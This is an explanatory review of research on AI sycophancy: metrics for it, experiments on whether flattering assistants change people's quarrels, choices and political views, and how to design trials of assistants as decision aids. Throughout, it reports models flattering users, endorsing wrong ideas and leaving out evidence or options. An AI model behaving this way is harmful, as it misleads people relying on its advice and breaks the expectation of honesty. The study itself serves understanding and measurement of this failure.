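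Suppose 60 of 100 users have a sound plan and 40 have a bad one. One assistant agrees with the 60 and corrects the 40. A second agrees with all 40 bad plans and 20 of the sound ones, and argues against the remaining 40 sound plans. Both have an agreement rate of 60%, but the first helps everyone and the second helps only 20 people. A third assistant contradicts everyone, for an agreement rate of zero. If its objections to the bad plans are correct, it helps 40 people, more than the second but far fewer than the first.

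Researchers therefore need two rates. If q is the share of users with sound plans, a the rate of agreement with those plans and b the rate of agreement with bad ones, then

- overall agreement = qa + (1 − q)b;
- appropriate replies = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b).

More agreement with bad plans raises the first figure and lowers the second. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) applies this idea to corrections by testing whether models accept right suggestions and resist wrong ones. Models that were willing to change their answers were not necessarily good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

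*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) extends it to longer conversations, in which a simulated user puts pressure on the model over five messages. A grader separately scores whether the model follows the evidence and whether it responds properly to the person. The model should change its mind when the user offers good evidence but not when she merely insists. It can be kind while disagreeing, and it should leave personal decisions to her. The eight models tended to give in, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which another model had failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

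For factual claims, researchers can decide which plans are sound before they test the model. For the job offer as a whole, they would also need to know what the woman cares about, which a transcript rarely shows.

### What a transcript can leave out

An assistant can also fail the woman without agreeing or disagreeing with anything she says. It might give accurate figures for moving and staying, question her assumptions and avoid all praise, but never suggest asking the new employer whether she could work from home three days a week. If that option would suit her best, leaving it out could matter more than flattery. A grader who looks only for flattery or a change of position would miss the omission.

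Omissions are hard to detect because no sentence in the reply is false. Of the papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered explicit agreement with checkable claims, and only 16 covered subtler support for the user's opinions, such as selective evidence or missing alternatives. The experts mostly regarded selective evidence as sycophantic, so researchers neglect it partly because it is harder to measure. Feng and colleagues found it in models' written reasoning on questions without a correct answer, where some models ignored trade-offs to justify the option the user had suggested. Researchers could look for it in advice by listing the reasonable options beforehand, as the makers of decision aids do, and checking which ones the assistant mentions.

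The user can also leave things out. The woman might say that her sister never helps with their mother, but not mention that the sister has three small children. The assistant could reason well from this account and still recommend a plan that depends on the sister's help. A friend of the family would notice the omission, but a grader who reads the same account can't.

Finally, the effect of flattery depends on how the person interprets it. Suppose the woman is 60% sure that her plan is sound, and that the assistant agrees with 95% of sound plans and 90% of bad ones. If she knows this, its agreement should raise her confidence only to (0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90) = 61%. She can ignore the praise and use the reply's information about rents. But if she thinks the assistant agrees with 90% of sound plans and only 30% of bad ones, the same reply, with the same sycophancy score, should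 raise her confidence to 82%.

Cheng and colleagues give a reason to expect the second reaction. People may believe a reply is neutral when it isn't, and they can't easily tell from a single conversation how readily a model agrees with everyone. Experiments on users are needed to find out whether people do discount flattery.

### Why the metrics are still useful

Sycophancy metrics are cheap, fast and repeatable. Cheng and colleagues scored more than 100,000 replies, whereas a trial might need thousands of people in each group to detect a small change in well-being. A developer can test every new version of a model with the same questions and find a problem before anyone relies on its advice.

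Sycophancy metrics are also useful for studying training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy in three small models after each stage of training. After the models were trained on example conversations, their scores were already at least 92% as high as after the next stage, in which models learn from people's preferences between replies. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 89% of experts had named learning from preferences as the main cause of sycophancy. The result may not hold for the largest models, but it gives developers a reason to check their example conversations as well.

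Sycophancy metrics measure a real failure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after acknowledging that it was sycophantic. People worry most about assistants agreeing with bad plans, and researchers can measure this fairly directly by using questions on which the user is known to be wrong. A high rate of agreement on such questions is good evidence of a fault, but a low rate isn't evidence that the assistant gives good advice.

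The risk increases when developers use a score as a training target. When Cheng and colleagues simply told models to be less validating and less indirect, the models stopped affirming users even where affirmation was appropriate. A developer who trains a model to disagree more should also test it on people with sound plans and count how often it talks people out of them.

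## Whether sycophancy makes decisions worse

An assistant's flattery may do little harm if people see through it. Two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether they do. In one, people who received approving advice about a quarrel felt surer that they were in the right and were less willing to make amends. In the other, people who talked to an assistant that mostly took their side ended up with views closer to those of people who had leaned the other way.

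### Approving advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, reported in the journal *Science* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the same researchers built *ELEPHANT*, but here the model grader recorded only whether a reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

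- 3,027 requests for advice, where people approved in 39% of cases and the models' rate was 48% higher;
- 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community had ruled against the writer, where the models approved in 51% of cases;
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, where the models approved in 47% of cases.

If the 49% covers all three sets, it can't be an ordinary ratio, because the human approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero. It is probably the average of the three gaps in percentage points. The Reddit posts also make a wide gap likely, because the researchers picked only posts where people had condemned the writer.

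To see how such approval affects people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts about a conflict. The Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all four. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the behaviour, wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how far they were in the right. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat with a model that was randomly assigned to take their side or not. The approving model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

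For example, the woman with the job offer might tell an assistant that she shouted at her sister, who had accused her of abandoning their mother. One model would say she had every right to be angry, and the other would say she had been unfair. The table shows people's ratings after the approving advice minus their ratings after the disapproving advice, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

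| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the advice | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
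| Trust in the adviser's ability | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Wish to ask the adviser again | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

People who received approving advice thought more highly of the adviser and were less inclined to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, half of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of people whose adviser had disapproved. The effects were smaller when participants discussed their own conflicts in the live chat, which is the better guide to everyday use. The effects may have been smaller because people know more about their own quarrels and have already made up their minds about them.

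The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, which made no clear difference to how much the advice swayed participants. The second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the same words less when they believed an AI had written them, but this made no clear difference to how much they were swayed. Participants who considered the adviser objective were swayed more. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

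The main weakness is that the experiments compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, and no group received neutral advice or no advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as quiet approval. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers had told the model that wrote the disapproving replies to be critical but polite. The experiments therefore can't show how much of each difference came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure.

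### The responses in *Science*

*Science* published the study with a commentary by the social psychologist Anat Perry, *In defense of social friction* (2026). Perry told *Scientific American* that disagreement with others feels unpleasant but that we learn from it, and that people who lose this feedback become worse at getting along with people. The experiments can't test that longer-term claim because each participant received advice only once.

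In a critical letter published in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but questioned what people should compare assistants with. According to passages quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic, so fewer people would use it.

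In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defended comparing the assistant with strangers who have no stake in the conflict, since many users expect the same neutrality from it. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results to those from Reddit. Cheng and colleagues left open whether friends and relatives would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

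This exchange matters more for the 49% figure than for the experiments, because the experiments compared two kinds of advice and didn't need a human baseline. For the woman, the answer depends on whom she would otherwise have asked. A loyal friend might have taken her side as readily as the assistant did, but her mother probably wouldn't have.

### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the group that was missing from the quarrel experiments, people who decided without any advice. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30 that other researchers had put together for an earlier study. They had to decide, for example, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest money and how much tax someone owed. Most decisions affected what they were paid. Each decision went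 like this:

1. The participant read about the decision and said which way they were leaning, such as towards giving a lot or towards giving little.
2. Chance assigned them to no conversation, an ordinary assistant, or an assistant whose instructions told it to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.
3. Those with an assistant talked to it for two and a half to four minutes. Both versions ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.
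4. The participant made the final decision.

The researchers measured sycophancy by listing the arguments for each side of every decision and having a model grader record which ones the assistant raised. On average, 62% of the ordinary assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. In all 30 tasks, the ordinary assistant also agreed with users more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them.

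If people took this support at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann call the distance between the two groups' average choices "divergence". Suppose that without a conversation, people who lean towards giving a lot give $1.80 on average and those who lean towards giving little give $0.80, a divergence of $1.00. If the averages after a conversation are $1.70 and $0.90, the divergence is $0.80, which is $0.20 less. Dividing this change by the standard deviation of choices among people without an assistant puts all 30 tasks on one scale. If the standard deviation is $1, the change is −0.20 standard deviations.

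For the real data, the researchers used the equation

choice = a + b₀U + b₁TU + b₂TD + error,

where U is 1 for people leaning towards the higher option and 0 for everyone else, D is 1 for those leaning towards the lower option and 0 for everyone else, and T is 1 for people who talked to the assistant. The number b₁ is the assistant's effect on the first group and b₂ its effect on the second. The change in divergence is b₁ − b₂. With the ordinary assistant, b₁ was −0.113 and b₂ was 0.103, so the change was −0.216. Both groups had moved towards each other.

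| | No conversation | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Distance between the groups, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change from no conversation (95% interval) | – | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between the groups by about a fifth, while the more sycophantic assistant barely narrowed it. Sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their original leaning, but not enough to leave them further apart than if they had decided alone. The estimates showed convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many were too uncertain to be conclusive individually. The strongest sign of divergence came from a question about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

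On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary assistant were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than people who hadn't. Random changes wouldn't explain that improvement, which suggests that conversations don't bring groups' choices closer together merely by making them more erratic. People who had talked to the assistant were also more confident in their choices, whether or not the task had a correct answer.

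The ordinary assistant seems fairly typical of what people use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing arguments, though about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. The researchers found no clear trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

### What experts expected

Few specialists saw this coming. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked for predictions. About 85% correctly expected the assistant to be sycophantic, but 82% expected a sycophantic assistant to drive people apart. Only 10% expected convergence at least as large as the actual result, which was 0.134 standard deviations on the measure used for this comparison. (For decisions with only two options, that measure replaces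 the choice itself with how sure people were about it.)

Most experts who predicted convergence seem to have expected flattery to backfire by making people suspicious. If so, convergence should have increased with more flattery, but it decreased. The survey may exaggerate how wrong the experts were, because the questions about sycophancy came first and drew attention to the danger. Still, the survey answers the complaint that the researchers chose tasks where nobody would expect any harm.

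### How people could discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that frequent users of AI assistants have learned to expect agreement and allow for it. In a simplified version of their argument, one person is inclined to give £50 to charity and another £10. The assistant estimates that £30 is best but shifts its advice £10 towards what each user favours, so it suggests £40 to the first and £20 to the second. Each person corrects for the slant they expect, then settles halfway between their original plan and the corrected advice.

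| Actual slant | Slant the users expect | Final amounts | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | £50 and £10 | £40 |
| £10 | £10 | £40 and £20 | £20 |
| £10 | None | £45 and £15 | £30 |
| £20 | £10 | £45 and £15 | £30 |
| £20 | None | £50 and £10 | £40 |

Users who fully correct for an assistant's sycophancy end up where honest advice would have led them. If the assistant is more sycophantic than they expect, they end up further apart than they would with honest advice, as happened in the experiment.

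But users who expect no slant at all still end up £10 closer when the slant is £10. Let D be the original distance between the two people, b the actual slant, e the slant they expect and k the share of the way they move towards the corrected advice. The final distance is

D − k[D − 2(b − e)].

Advice moves them further apart only if the slant they fail to notice, b − e, is more than half of D. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that people discount flattery. Some may believe everything the assistant tells them and still move towards each other, because it gives them some of the same information.

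The better evidence for discounting is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as asking better questions. Dan Jurafsky, one of Cheng's co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic replies affect people even when they recognise the flattery. Both could be true if people discount only some of the flattery.

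### Novices who were misled

A study of problem-solving suggests that beginners often don't notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. When a student had a wrong idea about the fault, one chatbot tended to endorse it and the other tended to correct it. The researchers scored each repair from 0% (the original program) to 100% (every fault fixed).

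Students improved the program by 49.3% on average with the correcting chatbot and by 4.8% with the sycophantic one, a gain that could easily be due to chance. They asked the two chatbots similar numbers of questions based on wrong ideas, and relied on both about equally often. But they followed bad advice for 47.4% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the correcting one. After a chatbot confirmed one student's wrong idea, the student spent several more messages trying to get irrelevant code to run.

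Afterwards, 17 of the 24 described no difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Some noticed that one was less helpful but blamed their own questions. They rated both about equally helpful and reliable, but gave the correcting chatbot more credit for suggesting alternatives.

The difference in performance is large, but it doesn't show that an ordinary assistant harms beginners. The researchers gave the solutions to a hidden model, which identified each student's mistakes for both chatbots, so the correcting chatbot had better information than most assistants would. They also encouraged students to state their guesses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to endorse. Because no group worked alone, the study can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made students perform worse than they would have without help.

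Sycophancy did less damage to the confidence-weighted accuracy of students' beliefs if they used AI heavily in daily life, which supports Conlon and Schwardmann's account. With only 24 participants, this is weak evidence, but it matches the finding about frequent users in a study of 1,500.

Assistants with no special instructions can also mislead people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to supply examples that fitted the user's guess, and people who used it became more confident over three rounds. Examples chosen at random from the true rule sometimes contradicted people's guesses. People who see only examples that fit their guess are unlikely to find out that it is wrong, however sceptical they are of praise.

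### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three experiments with 3,285 people to test whether sycophantic chatbots make political opinions more extreme. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four groups in the first experiment. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate the views of one group, told to question those of another, and given no special instructions for the third. The fourth group talked to it about cats and dogs.

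*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the chat about pets, the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The validating chatbot also raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The researchers had expected GPT-4o without special instructions to make opinions more extreme, but it didn't do so significantly. These are small changes after one short conversation, and the experiments measured opinions, not votes or other actions.

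The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots that gave one-sided facts changed how extreme people's opinions were, while those that agreed or disagreed without giving facts made no clear difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann found something similar in much less political tasks: the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A friendly tone also made little difference to the effects of advice about quarrels. Together, these findings suggest that developers should worry more about which facts and arguments an assistant leaves out than about how warmly it writes, although many sycophancy metrics measure warmth.

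### Why the findings differ

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. In both Cheng and colleagues' experiments and Conlon and Schwardmann's, people who used a more sycophantic assistant ended up closer to their initial views than people who used a less sycophantic one. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the group that had no conversation, their main finding would have been that added sycophancy left opposing groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart, which would have seemed to support Cheng and colleagues' findings on quarrels.

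Experiments that compare an assistant's agreement with its disagreement can make flattery look powerful even when people discount it. In the earlier example, the woman knows that her assistant agrees with 95% of sound plans and 90% of bad ones, so its agreement should raise her confidence only from 60% to 61%. Its disagreement should lower her confidence to (0.6 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 43%, because such an agreeable assistant rarely objects. The flattery would account for only one of the 18 percentage points between the two results.

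Criticism is unlikely to explain the whole effect on quarrels. In the gun-control experiment, where a chat about pets served as a baseline, validation accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the validating and questioning chatbots. Cheng and colleagues could also answer that some people in a quarrel would otherwise ask a friend rather than think it over alone. If that friend would have told them to apologise, critical advice is a fair comparison.

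Their manipulation was also stronger. The two kinds of advice took opposite sides on whether the user had behaved well, while the more sycophantic assistant in the 30 tasks still drew 23% of its arguments from the other side. Even a biased adviser can be useful if it mentions a drawback the user had missed. How much an assistant can add also depends on the subject. It can work out a tax bill from the figures it is given, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account and may have no facts to correct it with.

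Conlon and Schwardmann mostly measured decisions with money at stake, while Cheng and colleagues asked people what they were willing to do. The letters are closer to behaviour than ratings are, but Cheng and colleagues didn't follow participants to see whether they made up with anyone. In the donation trial by Maier and colleagues, the assistant affirmed people's plans far more often than human advisors did, but there was no clear difference in what people gave. Apologising is harder than saying you're willing to, so the effect on behaviour could be smaller than the effect on stated willingness. It could also be larger if people keep returning to an assistant that takes their side.

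Emotional stakes may matter as well. People's self-image usually depends more on believing they treated their sister fairly than on how they divide $3. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity is involved. Their best counterargument is that convergence was about the same in moral and non-moral tasks, so moral content alone can't explain the difference. But a moral choice about a stranger's money is very different from a family quarrel, and neither study included both.

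### Whether people want more flattery

The studies also seem to disagree about what users like. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approving advice and were more willing to return for it, and warned that this preference rewards developers for making sycophantic assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

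These results are compatible if people like support up to a point. They may prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that scolds them, but not prefer one that agrees even more. If so, developers have little reason to add flattery but may lose users by removing it.

Repeated use may also change whom people turn to. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic assistant became almost as inclined to seek advice from AI as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with a neutral assistant. Feeling understood explained more of this than feeling certain did. If the woman stops consulting her sister, she loses an adviser who knows things about their mother that the assistant doesn't. An experiment with a single conversation could not measure that loss.

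### Apologies, convergence and decision quality

None of these experiments measured decision quality as a whole. Willingness to apologise may benefit the other person without serving what the user values. If the woman's sister has demanded that she turn the job down, an apology might keep the peace and commit her to staying. That may be a good decision if peace with her sister matters most to her, but refusing may be better if she has given way to her sister all her life and wants to stop. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure what participants wanted from the relationship.

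In the imagined conflicts, participants who felt they were in the right were at least disagreeing with many outsiders. In the live chats, participants chose their own conflicts and nobody established who was at fault. Some of them may have done nothing wrong, and a critical model could have led them to apologize unnecessarily.

The best defence of Cheng and colleagues' measures is that people need to understand the other person's side, whatever they value. Approving replies mentioned that side less often, so they may have left participants less well informed. The decision would then be flawed even if refusing to apologise turned out to suit them. Researchers could check whether participants were less well informed by asking them to explain the other person's position.

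Convergence isn't a measure of decision quality either. With the scores used earlier, a woman who gives family time a weight of 0.40 should move, and one who gives it 0.80 should stay. If each leans towards the option that suits her, an assistant that persuades one of them to switch will make their choices converge but make her decision worse. For a preference-sensitive decision, a good assistant might well leave people's choices as far apart as they were, or further apart.

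Conlon and Schwardmann can reply that convergence was similar in tasks with and without a correct answer, and that people became more accurate in the tasks that had one. The assistant probably gave people useful information in both kinds of task. But only seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, and the gain in accuracy was small. For the other 23, the researchers relied on people's greater confidence that they had chosen what was best for them, and people can become more confident without choosing better. The accuracy result is still the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic assistant improves part of a decision. One of the seven tasks was to work out a person's income tax, which the woman left out when she estimated her pay.

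## Designing a trial of an assistant as a decision aid

A medical trial about implanted heart pumps is a useful model for a trial of an assistant because it tested both what patients knew and whether their choices fitted their values.

### The heart-pump trial

A left ventricular assist device is a pump that surgeons implant to support a failing heart. Some patients who can't have a transplant keep it for the rest of their lives. It can prolong life, but it requires major surgery, often causes complications and leaves the patient dependent on a machine and a carer. Allen, McIlvennan and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, tested a decision aid for this choice in six American hospital programmes. The aid was a 26-minute video and an eight-page pamphlet, and staff received two and a half hours of training.

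The trial, known as DECIDE-LVAD, used a staggered roll-out, also called a stepped-wedge design:

1. All six hospitals started with their usual teaching materials.
2. At four points in time, chance determined which hospitals switched to the decision aid next.
3. The researchers compared the 135 patients who enrolled before their hospital switched with the 113 who enrolled afterwards, allowing for differences between hospitals and for changes over time.

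This design suits help that involves training staff, because a nurse who has learned to explain the choice better can't avoid using that skill with patients in the control group.

| Measure | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before the teaching session | 59.5% | 59.1% |
| Knowledge straight after it | 64.9% | 70.0% |
| Knowledge a month after enrolment | 67.8% | 66.4% |
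| Correlation between values and the choice patients reported | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between values and treatment received | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Decisional conflict at one month (0 to 100) | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Regret at six months (0 to 100) | 12.1 | 19.1 |
| Received a pump within six months | 83.3% | 52.4% |

The aid improved both main outcomes, knowledge and value congruence. But the advantage in knowledge disappeared within a month, as patients without the aid caught up and those with it forgot some of what they had learned. A researcher who tested knowledge only at one month would have missed the earlier improvement.

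The improvement in value congruence is less certain than it looks. The researchers asked patients to place themselves on a ten-point scale between doing everything to live longer and avoiding major surgery and machines. They used answers from the one-month survey, in which patients also reported their choice, so some may have adjusted their stated values to fit it. Before the switch, 92% of patients said they had wanted the pump, which left little variation in choices for their values to explain.

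Patients' values were no more closely related to the treatment they received after the switch than before it. Allen and colleagues suggest this is because which treatment patients received was largely outside their control. For example, doctors ruled out 8% of patients before the switch and 24% after it. The woman with the job offer has more control because the employer has already said yes.

Conflict and regret did not improve. The researchers had predicted this for conflict, since patients who face a frightening choice instead of receiving false reassurance may feel more torn for a while. Regret at six months was 7 points higher after the switch, which could be due to chance. On these two scales alone, the aid would have looked useless or slightly harmful.

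The drop in the number of pumps isn't all due to the aid. By chance, the hospital that implanted the fewest pumps used the aid the longest, and patients who enrolled after the switch to the aid were less often in hospital when they enrolled. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but with only six hospitals they couldn't remove them all.

### Trials of language models as patient decision aids

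Few trials have tested language models as patient decision aids, and most are small. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, searched for studies up to February 2025 and found 33. Only three or four were randomised trials (the review's text and table give different counts). Most of the others assessed information or consent forms written by AI.

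Three trials published in 2026 measured decisional conflict:

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Decisional conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 125 with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms | ChatGPT before the appointment, after it, or not at all | Low in all groups, with no difference straight away or at three months |
| Lum and colleagues | 51 with hip or knee arthritis | A chatbot before seeing a surgeon, or usual care | Lower with the chatbot on some items, with no clear difference on others |
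| Tundealao and colleagues | 28 with cancer, eligible for a genetic test | A chatbot built on GPT-4, or a letter recommending genetic counselling | 33.4 with the chatbot and 53.3 with the letter at six months |

*Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* (Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton, 2026), the largest of the three studies, found no benefit from ChatGPT. Patients in all three groups also understood their diagnosis about equally well. Decisional conflict was already low, so ChatGPT could not have reduced it much.

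Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026) report in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)* that arthritis patients who had used the chatbot felt clearer about their values (8.3 against 22.6, where lower is clearer). But the results are preliminary, and the researchers tested many parts of the scale, so one or two could have come out favourably by chance. The trial planned to enrol 100 people, according to its registration, UC Davis' *Conversations in Health Literacy Using AI Technology for Osteoarthritis Patients*.

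In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues (2026) also found less regret with the chatbot than with the letter (17.5 against 37.1). Average knowledge scores were nearly the same, at 4.0 out of 10 with the chatbot and 3.9 with the letter. Eleven of the 15 patients with the chatbot took the genetic test, compared with one of the 13 others, and none of the 11 had a clearly harmful gene variant. The researchers acknowledge that reassuring results probably contributed to the lower conflict and regret. The chatbot also told patients that testing was "highly recommended", so it was partly a means of getting people tested.

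None of these three trials lists value congruence among its outcomes. In other recent work, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) compared consent talks before hip replacements with and without ChatGPT, and assessed patients' preferences and satisfaction (*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*). *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes a tool that suggests up to two treatment plans based on a patient's preferences and clinical data, but the study tested the tool's feasibility without a randomised comparison.

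Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou has completed a trial in which 492 cataract patients used either a chatbot or a conventional decision aid with a values exercise, but its registration, *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making*, gives no results. The main outcome of a related trial at the university's eye hospital, listed on the trial register MedPath, is whether patients make an informed choice two weeks later. This measure combines 12 questions about knowledge, six about attitudes and one about what the patient intends to do. It would come much closer to measuring decision quality than a conflict score, although patients don't always do what they intend.

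### Whom to recruit

A trial of an assistant should recruit people who face a real choice and haven't yet made it. If someone has already decided, a conversation can change how she feels about her choice but probably not what she does. In the arthritis trial, 81% of patients went on to have a joint replaced. If most of them had made up their minds before they enrolled, the chatbot could have improved few decisions.

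In a trial about job offers, researchers could enroll people who have a written offer and at least a week to answer it, and who put their chance of accepting between 20% and 80%. Careers offices and job sites could advertise the trial without telling employers who takes part. Researchers should also ask whether people would want an assistant's help, because in earlier experiments people valued AI support more when they had chosen it.

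### What to compare the assistant with

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What a better result with the assistant would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Using it is better than deciding alone | Few people decide entirely alone |
| Web search | It is better than looking things up | Search engines now show AI-written summaries |
| A standard decision aid | Conversation adds something to well-prepared information | Researchers would have to write an aid for most personal decisions |
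| A human adviser | It can do better than a person | Advisers vary and cost more |
| A differently trained assistant | The change in training helps | Both could be worse than no assistant |
| A chat about something unrelated | The advice helps, beyond the effect of having a chat | Few people would choose this as an alternative |

The UK AI Security Institute used an unrelated chat as the comparison in its trial, which suited a study of well-being because any conversation can affect mood. A developer deciding whether to offer help with job decisions would learn more from a comparison with web search or a standard decision aid.

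A weak comparison can make an assistant look better than it is. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,297 parents of children eligible for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. Parents who talked to a chatbot were more willing to vaccinate than parents who received no message, but ordinary public health materials had the largest effect. After 45 days, only the materials still had an effect on willingness, and neither the chatbot nor the materials increased the number of vaccinations parents reported.

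A trial that compares a decision aid with good usual care can miss the benefit the aid would add to poorer care. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* reports that women with and without the aid felt about equally well informed. They scored 18 and 19, respectively, on the part of the decisional conflict scale that measures this, where lower scores are better. The researchers suggest that aids may not further reduce decisional conflict when patients already have good support.

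Having no comparison group is worse still. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients' conflict scores fell from 43.5 to 9.4 after counselling with a decision aid, but they also fell from 56.6 to 9.9 after counselling without it. Without the second group, the first drop would have looked like a large benefit of the aid.

People may also change their minds just because someone asks them to think again. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review about advice to surgeons, recommends giving both groups a chance to reconsider, so that researchers can separate the model's effect from the effect of reconsidering. In the job offer example, too, both groups should say which way they are leaning, spend the same amount of time on the decision, and then say which way they are leaning now.

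### What to randomise when people already use assistants

The simplest trial randomises access, giving an assistant to some people and not to others. This was practical for Wood and colleagues in 2024, when 98.8% of their patients had never used a chatbot for medical questions, but it is harder now. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study of 25 patients who used language models to prepare for appointments, interpret what doctors had told them and negotiate treatment decisions. If people like these are in the usual-care group, some of that group will be using an assistant too.

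Researchers can ask the comparison group not to use an assistant until they have answered the employer, but some will anyway. Researchers should still analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to. If they dropped the people who disobeyed, they might remove those with the hardest decisions from one group only.

A trial can also randomise encouragement. Everyone remains free to use an assistant, but half receive an invitation and a short guide, much as the coin in Levitt's study encouraged people to make a change. This resembles ordinary life but requires many more people. Suppose 70% of the encouraged group and 50% of the others use an assistant, and that using it raises value congruence by 10 percentage points. Only the extra 20% benefit from the encouragement, so congruence rises by 0.20 × 10 = 2 points overall. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 people per group,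 25 times as many as detecting a rise to 60%.

Developers can also randomise the model's behaviour. Everyone still gets an assistant, but one version might question the user's figures and suggest alternatives while the other behaves as usual. Developers can use the result to choose which version to release. This design doesn't show whether people would have decided better without either version.

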